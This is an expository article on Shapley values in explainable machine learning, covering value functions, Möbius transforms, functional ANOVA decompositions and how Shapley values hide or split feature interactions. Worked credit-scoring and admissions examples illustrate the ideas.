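# Shapley values, additive model components and feature interactions

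## Explaining a prediction by adding up feature contributions

A Shapley value is the share of a single prediction attributed to one input of a predictive model. Machine-learning researchers took it from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Statisticians break down a model differently, by writing it as a sum of simpler functions, some of one input and some of several. An exact relation between the two methods lets one work out which facts about a model can be recovered from its Shapley values and which cannot.

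Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns one number $f(x)$. A lender's model might take an applicant's income and payment history and return a credit score. Explaining such a prediction means working out how much each of that applicant's features moved their score. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this the attribution problem and distinguish it from asking which features matter across a whole data set.

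The answer usually takes a very simple form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method and software package called SHAP, and they noticed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction with the same small linear formula:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. When every feature is present, the total should equal $f(x)$. If an applicant scores 50 points above the baseline, the explanation is a list of contributions that add up to 50.

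### Predicting with some features missing

Switching a feature off is difficult because most trained models cannot run with an input missing. One early method retrained the model on every subset of the features, which requires $2^d$ models for $d$ features. Later methods keep the one trained model and average over values of the missing features. Both approaches need a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Most of the literature uses one of two such functions.

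The interventional value function (also called marginal) fills in the unknown features from their own joint distribution and ignores the values of the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values, and $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw of the others. Suppose the lender knows only that an applicant has a flawless payment history. The interventional rule pairs that history with each past applicant's income, computes the score for each pair and averages the scores.

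The observational value function (also called conditional) fills in the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

For the same applicant, the lender would now average only over past applicants who also had a flawless payment history. If those people tend to earn more than other applicants, the observational figure also reflects their higher incomes.

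Under both rules, $v$ equals the prediction $f(x)$ when every feature is known and the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which serves as the baseline, when none is known. When only some features are known, the two rules coincide if the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), stresses that they otherwise generally lead to different explanations. A third, simpler rule replaces each unknown feature with its value in one fixed reference input, which is the interventional rule with a single comparison case instead of a whole population.

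*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of how much the two main rules can differ. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. Both features are 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and they are always equal in the data. For the input $(1, 1)$, when only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the interventional rule leaves the prediction at the average, so $v(\{2\}) = 1/2$. The observational rule gives $v(\{2\}) = 1$, because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$ in the data.

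Janzing and his co-authors conclude that the interventional rule is the right one for explaining a model. The term comes from the study of causation, where intervening means setting a variable instead of observing it. Here, the only causal effect considered is that of the model's inputs on its output. For example, typing a higher income into the form changes the score through $f$. Neither value function shows whether a real pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

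Because the interventional rule ignores the dependence between known and unknown features, it can evaluate the model on people who could not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of payment history. The observational rule stays within the data but is hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi consider its most literal version, which averages the predictions over training examples that match the applicant on the known features. If none of the applicant's values occurs elsewhere in the data, the applicant is the only match once any feature is known, so every feature receives the same credit regardless of the model.

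Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the interventional and observational rules depends on the purpose, and they tried both on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset the top-ranked ones to their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. For the second, they combined real gene-expression data from leukemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result nearly follows from the definitions, since the interventional rule describes resetting an input by hand. The gene result is more informative, though it concerns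 using the model to learn about the data.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational rule but, to make the computation feasible, assumed that features are independent, which turns the observational rule into the interventional one. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "SHAP value" alone which rule was used to compute a number.

### The Shapley value

With a value function, the features resemble players in a cooperative game, where any group $S$ of players can earn $v(S)$ together. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value for such games in 1953, and it became what Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls a "central solution concept" of the field. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

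In terms of features, the procedure goes as follows. Start with nothing known, reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that change over all $d!$ possible orders. Many orders have the same features ahead of $i$, and collecting them gives the usual formula, with $N$ for the set of all features:

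$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/3 when $S$ contains both other features, and 1/6 for each $S$ that contains only one of them.

In the lender example, the credit score is in points above the average applicant, income is feature 1 and payment history is feature 2. Suppose the value function for one applicant is 0 with nothing known, 10 with income alone, 20 with payment history alone and 50 with both. The two features can be added in only two orders.

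| Order of arrival | Income adds | Payment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Payment history first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

So income gets 20 points and payment history gets 30, and together they account for the whole 50.

Plenty of other rules would also split 50 points in two. The case for this one rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the numbers add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the prediction minus the baseline.
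- Symmetry: if two features change $v$ by the same amount whenever either joins a set that contains neither, they get the same number.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$, whatever set it joins, gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley's formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity (linearity without the weights) determine the value of a game $v$ even if we impose them only on $v$ restricted to each group of its players and on sums and differences of these restricted games. This largely answers the objection that the axioms cover every possible game when the lender cares about only one.

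The interventional value function is an average of single-reference value functions, one for each comparison case. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, they can be computed against each case separately and then averaged. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) explains this for the usual situation, in which an analyst compares one prediction with many background examples.

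But all four axioms concern $v$, while a person who wants an explanation cares about $f$. In the example where the model ignores its second feature, that feature's interventional Shapley value is 0. Its observational Shapley value is 1/4, the average of 1 − 1/2 (arriving first) and 1 − 1 (arriving second). This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the second feature changes the observational $v$ even though it never changes $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression, where the observational rule gave credit to seven of the ten features even though they had no role in the model. They argue that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless for model explanation because there are many possible value functions. That seems too strong, since the theorem holds for any $v$, though it doesn't help in choosing one.

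Researchers used Shapley values to explain individual predictions before SHAP. Herren and co-authors credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2014 and Datta and colleagues in 2016 with earlier versions. Lundberg and Lee then brought several methods under the one linear formula and showed that, for a fixed way of treating missing features, only the Shapley values meet three requirements close to the axioms above.

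### Additive models and interactions

Some models need much less explaining, because their structure already separates the features. In a linear model each feature contributes a coefficient times its value. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and dropped the straight lines. They replaced each linear term with a smooth function estimated from the data:

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

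This is a generalized additive model, or GAM, and the two statisticians published a book called *Generalized Additive Models* in 1990. The curve for income might rise steeply at low incomes and level off at higher ones. Anyone can plot it, and it is the same for every applicant, whatever their payment history.

That last property is also the limitation. Perhaps a high income helps an applicant a good deal if they have always paid on time and hardly at all if they have not. No sum of single-feature curves can express this. It takes a term that depends on income and payment history jointly, and such a term is an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, accordingly define a GAM of order $n$ as a function that one can write as

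$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\ |S| \le n} f_S(x_S)$$

Each $f_S$ is a component. A component of one feature is a main effect, and a component of two or more features is an interaction. The order of a component is the number of features in it, and the order of a model is the highest order among the components needed to write it. An ordinary GAM has order 1. When $n = d$, every function fits the definition, because it can be written as a single component of all its features.

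The credit score shows signs of an interaction between income and payment history. Income adds 10 points when it is the first feature known and 30 when payment history is already known, so the two features together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. If the lender used the interventional value function, such a surplus can come only from a term in $f$ that contains both features.

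It would be natural to ask for the size of that term, but the components of a function are not unique. The function $x_1 x_2$ looks like a pure interaction. It also equals

$$(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1) + x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

which has two main effects and a different interaction. Both expressions give identical predictions for every input, so no amount of testing the model could favor one over the other. To speak of *the* main effect of income, one needs a further rule that fixes what belongs in each component.

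The oldest such rule is the functional ANOVA, which makes the components uncorrelated with each other when the features are independent. It grew out of the analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie used in 1923 to divide the variation in an experiment among its factors and their combinations. *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (2012) credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending the idea from experimental grids to functions in 1948. The usual citation is his paper from that year, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, but it is mainly about averages of a function over all selections from a sample. In their memoir *Wassily Hoeffding*, Fisher and van Zwet date his decomposition of an arbitrary function to an unpublished paper of 1961.

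A value function also gives a rule of this kind, through an alternating sum called the Möbius transform. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the interventional version to show that a single number can be misleading. Their model is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. For an individual with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the Shapley value of the first feature is 0 because its main effect of 0.4 and its share of the interaction, −0.4, cancel. Someone who saw only the zero might well conclude that the feature played no part in the prediction.

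Similarly, the lender's applicant cannot tell from the numbers 20 and 30 whether income and payment history interact in the model. A model with no interaction, which gives 20 points for income alone, 30 for payment history alone and 50 for both, would have produced the same explanation.

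## How a value function splits a model into components

An explanation that lists groups of features as well as single features could show the applicant the interaction. It might assign some points to income, some to payment history and some to the two together. But a function can be split into components in more than one way, so someone has to decide how to divide the score among these entries.

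### One function, many decompositions

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a flawless payment history. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, let $x_2$ be 1 for a flawless history and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 for approval. One way to write $f$ has no main effects at all, only an interaction component that equals 1 when the applicant has either advantage. Another way uses the identity

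$$x_1 \text{ OR } x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Now each advantage is worth a full point, and the interaction takes a point away from people who have both. Although both versions describe the same lender, someone reading the first would conclude that income does nothing by itself, while someone reading the second would conclude that income alone is enough.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, draw four additive models of two yes-or-no features side by side. Their interaction terms look like different logical operations, among them AND, OR and XOR (exactly one of the two), but all four models give identical outputs. Continuous features leave the same freedom, as with $x_1x_2$ earlier. For any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

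$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = (x_1 - \alpha)(x_2 - \beta) + (1 + \beta)x_1 + (1 + \alpha)x_2 - \alpha\beta$$

The left side has two main effects, each with slope 1. Setting $\alpha = \beta = -1$ turns the right side into $(x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1$, which has no main effects. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the prediction variance in the first form and all of it in the second.

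Requiring the interaction to average zero isn't enough to fix this. For standardized features with correlation $\rho$, the average of $(x_1 - \alpha)(x_2 - \beta)$ is $\rho + \alpha\beta$, so the requirement determines only the product $\alpha\beta$. At a correlation of 0.3, choosing $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = -1$ removes the first feature's main effect and gives the second a slope of 1.3. Swapping the two values removes the second feature's main effect instead and gives that slope to the first.

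At the extreme, one can put all of $f$ into the component that contains every feature and set the other components to zero. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call this the trivial decomposition. They also prove that every function has a unique minimal collection of feature groups from which one can build it. For $x_1 + x_2x_3$ the collection consists of $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, so every decomposition needs a component that contains both feature 2 and feature 3. Whether those two features interact therefore depends only on $f$, but the size of the interaction, and how much is left for the main effects, also depends on the rule used to choose a decomposition.

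### The Möbius transform

A value function supplies such a rule. For one applicant and a group $S$ of features, the Möbius transform of $v$ is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T)$$

The sign is plus when $T$ lacks an even number of the members of $S$ and minus when it lacks an odd number. For a single feature this gives $m(\{1\}) = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and for a pair

$$m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

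The last term adds the baseline back once, because subtracting both single-feature values removes it twice. One can also compute $m(S)$ by working up from the smallest groups, subtracting $m(T)$ from $v(S)$ for every smaller group $T$ inside $S$, including the empty one.

For the applicant in the running example, the calculation takes one line per group.

| What the lender knows | $v$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
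| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 10 | 10 |
| Payment history | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 |

Income has a main effect of 10 points, payment history has a main effect of 20, and their interaction adds another 20. The model without an interaction, whose value function was 20, 30 and 50, has main effects of 20 and 30 and an interaction of 0. Its Shapley values are the same as this applicant's, but its Möbius transform is different.

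The transform loses no information, because summing $m(T)$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$ gives back $v(S)$. Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after a 1963 paper on bargaining by John Harsanyi. The name "Möbius transform" comes from combinatorics, where Gian-Carlo Rota developed the general theory of such inversions in 1964.

With more features, the transform can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in $v$. Gevaert and Saeys use a game in which three players earn 1, 2 and 4 on their own. The first and second together earn 3, the first and third earn 5, the second and third earn 7, and all three earn 8. The transform is 1, 2 and 4 for the single players, 1 for the pair of the second and third, and 0 for every other group. So the only interaction is between the second and third players, and the first player adds exactly 1 to any group they join.

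The transform also accounts for each step in the Shapley procedure. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the relevant identity: when feature $i$ joins a group $C$, the value changes by

$$v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) = \sum_{S \subseteq C} m(S \cup \{i\})$$

These are the terms that contain $i$ and otherwise only members of $C$. In the credit example, income adds 30 points when it arrives second, 10 from its own term and 20 from the interaction.

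Another way to understand the transform is to build $v$ out of very simple games. In the single-term game for a group $R$, a set of players earns 1 if it includes every member of $R$ and 0 otherwise:

$$u_R(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \subseteq S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $d$ features there are $2^d - 1$ such games, one for each non-empty group. They are linearly independent and there are exactly enough of them, so every value function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of single-term games in exactly one way. The weights are the numbers $m(R)$. The applicant's value function, for instance, is

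$$v = 10\,u_{\{\text{income}\}} + 20\,u_{\{\text{history}\}} + 20\,u_{\{\text{income},\,\text{history}\}}$$

We can picture this as three separate bonuses, where the applicant receives the last one only once the lender knows both facts. Any rule that is linear in $v$ is determined by how it divides each bonus separately. The Shapley value divides each bonus equally among the features it depends on.

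### The Shapley-GAM and the two-way correspondence

The numbers 10, 20 and 20 belong to one applicant. Repeating the calculation for every possible input $x$ makes each $m(S)$ a function of $x$. For these functions to be components of the model, the one for $S$ must depend only on the features in $S$, and together they must add up to $f$.

Bordt and von Luxburg found what this requires of the value function. Write $v_x$ for the value function at input $x$. It must satisfy two conditions:

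- $v_x(N) = f(x)$, so that knowing every feature returns the prediction.
- $v_x(S)$ depends only on the coordinates of $x$ that belong to $S$.

They call such a value function subset-compliant. The interventional and observational value functions qualify, as does the rule that uses one fixed reference input. A rule that filled in a missing income with values close to the applicant's actual income would not qualify, because the prediction from payment history alone would still vary with income.

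Their theorem is that every subset-compliant value function fixes one decomposition of $f$, with components

$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v_x(T)$$

This decomposition is called the Shapley-GAM. Under the observational rule, for example, the main effect of feature $i$ is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_i = x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Despite its name, the Shapley-GAM is not necessarily simple, since it may contain interactions of every order up to $d$. Its components are fixed functions, so two applicants with the same income get the same main effect of income, even if their other features differ. Their Shapley values for income can differ.

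The proof first shows that $f_S$ depends only on $x_S$. This follows from the second condition, because the formula for $f_S$ uses $v_x$ only at subsets of $S$. To show that the components add up to $f$, we count how often $v_x(T)$ appears in their sum for a particular $T$. It appears once for each group $S$ that contains $T$, with a plus sign if $S$ has an even number of features outside $T$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. A non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, so these terms cancel unless $T$ contains every feature. The only term left is $v_x(N)$, which equals $f(x)$ by the first condition. Bordt and von Luxburg's proof is longer because they derive the decomposition as the most detailed member of a family of Shapley-based explanations.

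The converse also holds. Take any decomposition of $f$ whatsoever, with components $g_S$, and define a value function by adding up the components whose features are all known:

$$v_x(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} g_T(x_T)$$

This value function is subset-compliant because it uses only coordinates in $S$ and gives the full sum $f(x)$ when $S = N$. In the formula for $f_S$, each $g_T$ then appears once for every group between $T$ and $S$, with alternating signs. By the same counting argument, everything cancels except $g_S$, so the Shapley-GAM of this value function is the original decomposition. No other value function could produce it, because the Möbius transform is invertible.

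Choosing a decomposition is therefore equivalent to choosing how to remove features. For example, the trivial decomposition comes from a value function that stays at zero until every feature is known. It is a valid formula for $f$, but it is hard to defend as an account of what the model predicts when the lender knows only some of the features. People who have no view about what belongs in "the main effect of income" may well have one about what the model should predict from income alone, and the correspondence lets them use that view to decide what the main effect should contain.

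Gevaert and Saeys prove a related result for procedures that decompose a whole class of functions instead of a single one. Each such procedure corresponds to a way of removing features, and vice versa. Their result covers removal by averaging, substituting reference values or training a new model without the features. The idea also extends to models that output more than one number. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) applies the transform to predictions that change over time, computing a separate set of components at each time point.

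### The interventional rule and partial dependence

The Möbius formula says how to compute the interventional components but not what sort of functions they are. Hiabu and colleagues found a condition that characterizes them directly. For every set $S$ of features,

$$\sum_{T:\ T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \int f_T(x_T)\, p_S(x_S)\, dx_S = 0$$

where $p_S$ is the joint density of the features in $S$. In words: pick some features and average over them, using their joint distribution. The components that contain at least one of those features must then cancel each other out. What is left of $f$ is the sum of the components that contain none of them.

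If the features averaged over are the unknown ones, the average is by definition the interventional value function. Under the condition, $v_x(S)$ is therefore the sum of the components for subsets of $S$. Inverting that sum gives the Möbius formula, so exactly one decomposition satisfies the condition, regardless of how the model was originally written.

Their example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ is small enough to work through in full. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of $X_1X_2$ equals their correlation, 0.3. The interventional value function is:

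- $v_x(\emptyset) = 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, because the two linear terms average zero.
- $v_x(\{1\}) = x_1$, because averaging over the second feature removes both $x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$.
- $v_x(\{2\}) = x_2$, for the same reason.
- $v_x(\{1,2\}) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$.

The Möbius transform turns these into four components:

$$f_\emptyset = 0.6, \qquad f_1 = x_1 - 0.6, \qquad f_2 = x_2 - 0.6, \qquad f_{12} = 2x_1x_2 + 0.6$$

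Averaging over the first feature turns $f_1$ into −0.6 and $f_{12}$ into 0.6, which sum to zero as the condition requires. The correlation enters the calculation only through the baseline, the one case in which both features are unknown.

For the individual with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the prediction is −1.1. The first row of the table below gives the interventional components of this prediction. The other rows give its components when the value function uses a fixed reference input instead.

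| Value function | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Reference input (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Reference input (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | −5.1 | 0 |
| Reference input (−½, −½) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Every row adds up to −1.1. With the reference input (1, 1), the individual's first feature equals its reference value, so both components that contain it are zero. With (−½, −½), the main effects are zero for every individual, because setting either feature to −½ makes $f$ constant in the other one.

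Many analysts already plot parts of the interventional decomposition, which gives it a practical advantage over the others. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it for income, the lender sets every past applicant's income to the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of incomes. Each average is the interventional value function with only income known, so the plot shows the main effect of income plus the constant $f_\emptyset$. Hiabu and colleagues note that theirs is the only identification rule that matches these plots.

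In the example, the partial dependence plot for the first feature is the line $0.6 + (x_1 - 0.6) = x_1$, which has slope 1. But for the individual with $x_2 = -0.7$, the slope of $f$ in the first feature is $1 + 2 \times (-0.7) = -0.4$, so raising $x_1$ would lower this person's prediction. The plot doesn't show this reversal because it comes entirely from the interaction component.

The same averaging property can be used to remove a feature from a trained model. Deleting every component that contains the feature leaves the model's average over that feature. Hiabu and colleagues tried this on simulated salaries, where men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Everyone earned one unit per weekly hour, and men received an extra 20 units. An ensemble of decision trees trained on these data predicted a median gap of 29.79 between men and women. Retraining it without the variable for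 sex left the gap at 29.79, because most applicants' sex could be predicted from their working hours. Deleting the components that contained sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.57, about what the difference in hours would produce.

That success depends on knowing how the data arose. In the simulation, sex affected hours and both affected salary, and the researchers considered the gap due to hours acceptable. Nobody knows the causal structure of the Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting income. The gaps there were 0.13 for the full model, 0.07 after retraining and 0.05 after deleting components, so deleting components had a much smaller advantage over retraining than in the simulation.

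### Functional ANOVA for independent features

When the features are independent, the interventional and observational value functions are equal, so they split the model into the same components. Each component then averages to zero over any one of its own features.

For any feature $i$ in $S$, the terms of the Möbius formula for the component $f_S$ form pairs $v_x(T \cup \{i\}) - v_x(T)$, each with a plus or minus sign, where $T$ does not contain $i$. If the features are independent, averaging $v_x(T \cup \{i\})$ over feature $i$ gives $v_x(T)$, so every pair averages to zero, and so does $f_S$.

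Any two different components are therefore uncorrelated. At least one feature belongs to only one of them, and averaging their product over that feature first gives zero, because the component that contains the feature averages to zero and the other does not change. This decomposition is called the functional ANOVA. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) states the classical theorem that, when the features are independent, the components of any function with finite variance are the Möbius transform of the conditional expectations $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_T]$.

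Because the components are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. If the two features in $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ are independent, the constant is 0 and the other components are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$. Their variances are 1, 1 and 4, so the interaction accounts for two thirds of the total. Rewriting the function with other values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would increase the interaction's variance. Lengerich and colleagues recommend the functional ANOVA for this reason. They count as interaction only what no function of fewer features can express, which keeps the variance of the higher-order components as small as possible.

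The rule also settles the dispute over the lender who approves anyone with a high income or a flawless payment history. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, half have a flawless history, and the two are independent. The constant is then 0.75, the approval rate. A high income adds 0.25 and a lower income subtracts 0.25. A flawless history adds 0.25 and a flawed one subtracts 0.25. The interaction is 0.25 for applicants with exactly one of the two advantages and −0.25 for those with both or neither.

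These numbers depend on both the lender's rule and the population of applicants, as Lengerich and colleagues stress. If the rule stayed the same but 90% of applicants had a flawless history, the main effect of a high income would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, because most people would be approved without it.

Early drafts of *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* did not distinguish the Möbius components from those of the functional ANOVA, which Herren and Hahn later corrected. By the Möbius identity, the components always add up to the prediction, even when the features are dependent, but they can be read as functional ANOVA terms only if the features are independent. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.3, the four components add up to $f$ at every input, but the two main effects average −0.6 instead of zero and have a correlation of 0.3 with each other.

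## How Shapley values divide interactions among features

A prediction's Shapley values follow from its components by simple arithmetic. For the applicant in the running example, income has a main effect of 10 points, payment history has a main effect of 20, and their interaction is 20. Adding half of the interaction to each main effect gives the Shapley values, which are 20 for income and 30 for payment history.

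The same rule works for any number of features. In terms of the Möbius transform, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

where the sum runs over every group $S$ that contains feature $i$. Writing $m(S)$ as the component $f_S$ at the input $x$ gives

$$\phi_i(x) = f_i(x_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk}(x_i, x_j, x_k) + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_N(x)$$

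A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its main effect, half of each pair component that contains it, a third of each triple component that contains it, and so on. In the earlier three-player game, the players earn 1, 2 and 4 on their own, and the second and third earn an extra 1 together. Their Shapley values are therefore 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

### Where the equal shares come from

The proof starts with a single-term game, whose value is 1 when every member of a group $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. A feature outside $R$ never changes the value, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. Any two members of $R$ are interchangeable, because the value is 0 while either is missing, so symmetry gives all members equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to 1, so each member gets $1/|R|$. Any value function $v$ with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of such games with weights $m(R)$, so by linearity a feature's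 Shapley value is the sum of $m(R)/|R|$ over all groups $R$ that contain it. If $v(\emptyset)$ is not zero, subtracting it from $v$ changes no Shapley value.

Averaging over random orders also splits the bonus $m(R)$ equally among the features in $R$. When features are added one at a time, the bonus goes to whichever member of $R$ is added last, and each member is last in the same fraction of orders, $1/|R|$.

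Gevaert and Saeys use the single-term argument to show that the Shapley value is unique, following a 1975 proof by Pradeep Dubey. Bordt and von Luxburg trace the formula for a single value function to a 1997 theorem by Michel Grabisch. They also list three later papers in which researchers independently found variants of it. Keevers did so in 2020, Herren and colleagues started from the functional ANOVA, and Hiabu and colleagues started from partial dependence plots. Grabisch's theorem concerns one table of numbers. In the machine-learning versions, the numbers are values of fixed functions $f_S$, so one can ask what can be learned about the model from a Shapley value.

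### Dividing variance instead of a prediction

The statistician Art Owen applied the Shapley value to a whole population of predictions. Owen (2014), in *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value*, let $v(S)$ be the part of the variance of $f$ that the features in $S$ explain:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

If the features are independent, the conditional expectation is the sum of the functional ANOVA components for subsets of $S$. Those components are uncorrelated, so $v(S)$ is the sum of their variances $\sigma_T^2$. The Möbius transform recovers the individual variances, and the equal split gives

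$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|}$$

Engineers had long used two other summaries, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. A feature's lower Sobol' index is the variance of its main effect, and its upper index is the sum of the variances of all components that contain the feature. Owen proved that the Shapley value always lies between them. For the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with independent features, where the component variances were 1, 1 and 4, each feature has a lower index of 1, an upper index of 5 and a Shapley value of 3. The Shapley values add up to the total variance of 6, while the lower indices add up to 2 and the upper ones to 10. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, write that Owen proposed using the Shapley value because the Sobol' indices do not add up to the total variance.

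*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) notes that Shapley values for explained variance are never negative, so the shares cannot cancel. However, these values describe the population and do not explain an individual applicant's score. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) makes the same point about Sobol' indices.

### Different models, identical Shapley values

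With $d$ features, a value function that assigns zero to the empty set consists of $2^d - 1$ numbers, but there are only $d$ Shapley values. For ten features, 1,023 numbers are reduced to 10. Any linear rule that returns one number per feature discards at least as much information, so splitting interactions equally doesn't cause the size of the loss. The equal split determines which models become indistinguishable by their Shapley values.

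With two features, we can describe every combination of main effects and interaction that gives the same Shapley values. Suppose the Shapley values are 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If the interaction between them is $t$ points, the main effects must be $20 - t/2$ and $30 - t/2$, because each feature's Shapley value includes half of the interaction.

| Interaction $t$ | Income alone | Payment history alone | Both |
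|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | −10 | 0 | 50 |

The row with $t = 0$ is the purely additive score, and the row with $t = 20$ is the applicant's actual score. In the top row, the two features partly substitute for each other. In the bottom row, payment history alone has no effect on the score, and income alone lowers it. If the lender lost the applicant's payment history and had to rely on income alone, the score would drop by 20, 30, 40 or 60 points, depending on the row, yet the Shapley value of payment history is 30 in all four.

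Components with opposite signs can also cancel, which gives a feature a Shapley value of zero even when changing it would change the prediction. In the correlated example $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, the first feature has a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4 for the person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$. The second feature gets −1.3 − 0.4 = −1.7, the entire difference between the prediction of −1.1 and the baseline of 0.6. But raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 would lower the prediction to −1.5. The Shapley value of the first feature is $x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3$, which is zero along a curve that also passes through $(0.6, -0.5)$ and $(0.3, 0)$.

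Plotting the first feature's Shapley values for many people might show that the feature matters, but Hiabu and colleagues argue that it would not correct this person's value. Averaging the absolute Shapley values over the population, the usual measure of a feature's overall importance, doesn't solve the problem either, because the shares have already cancelled within each person's value. They suggest taking the absolute value of each share before adding, which would give the first feature 0.8 here instead of 0.

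*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with higher stakes. A university scores applicants by $g + d - 2dg$, where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 for department 1 and −1 for the other department. It admits anyone who scores above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If the two variables are independent and average zero, the woman's main effects are both 1 and the interaction is −2. Both of her Shapley values are therefore zero, even though changing only her sex would reverse the decision.

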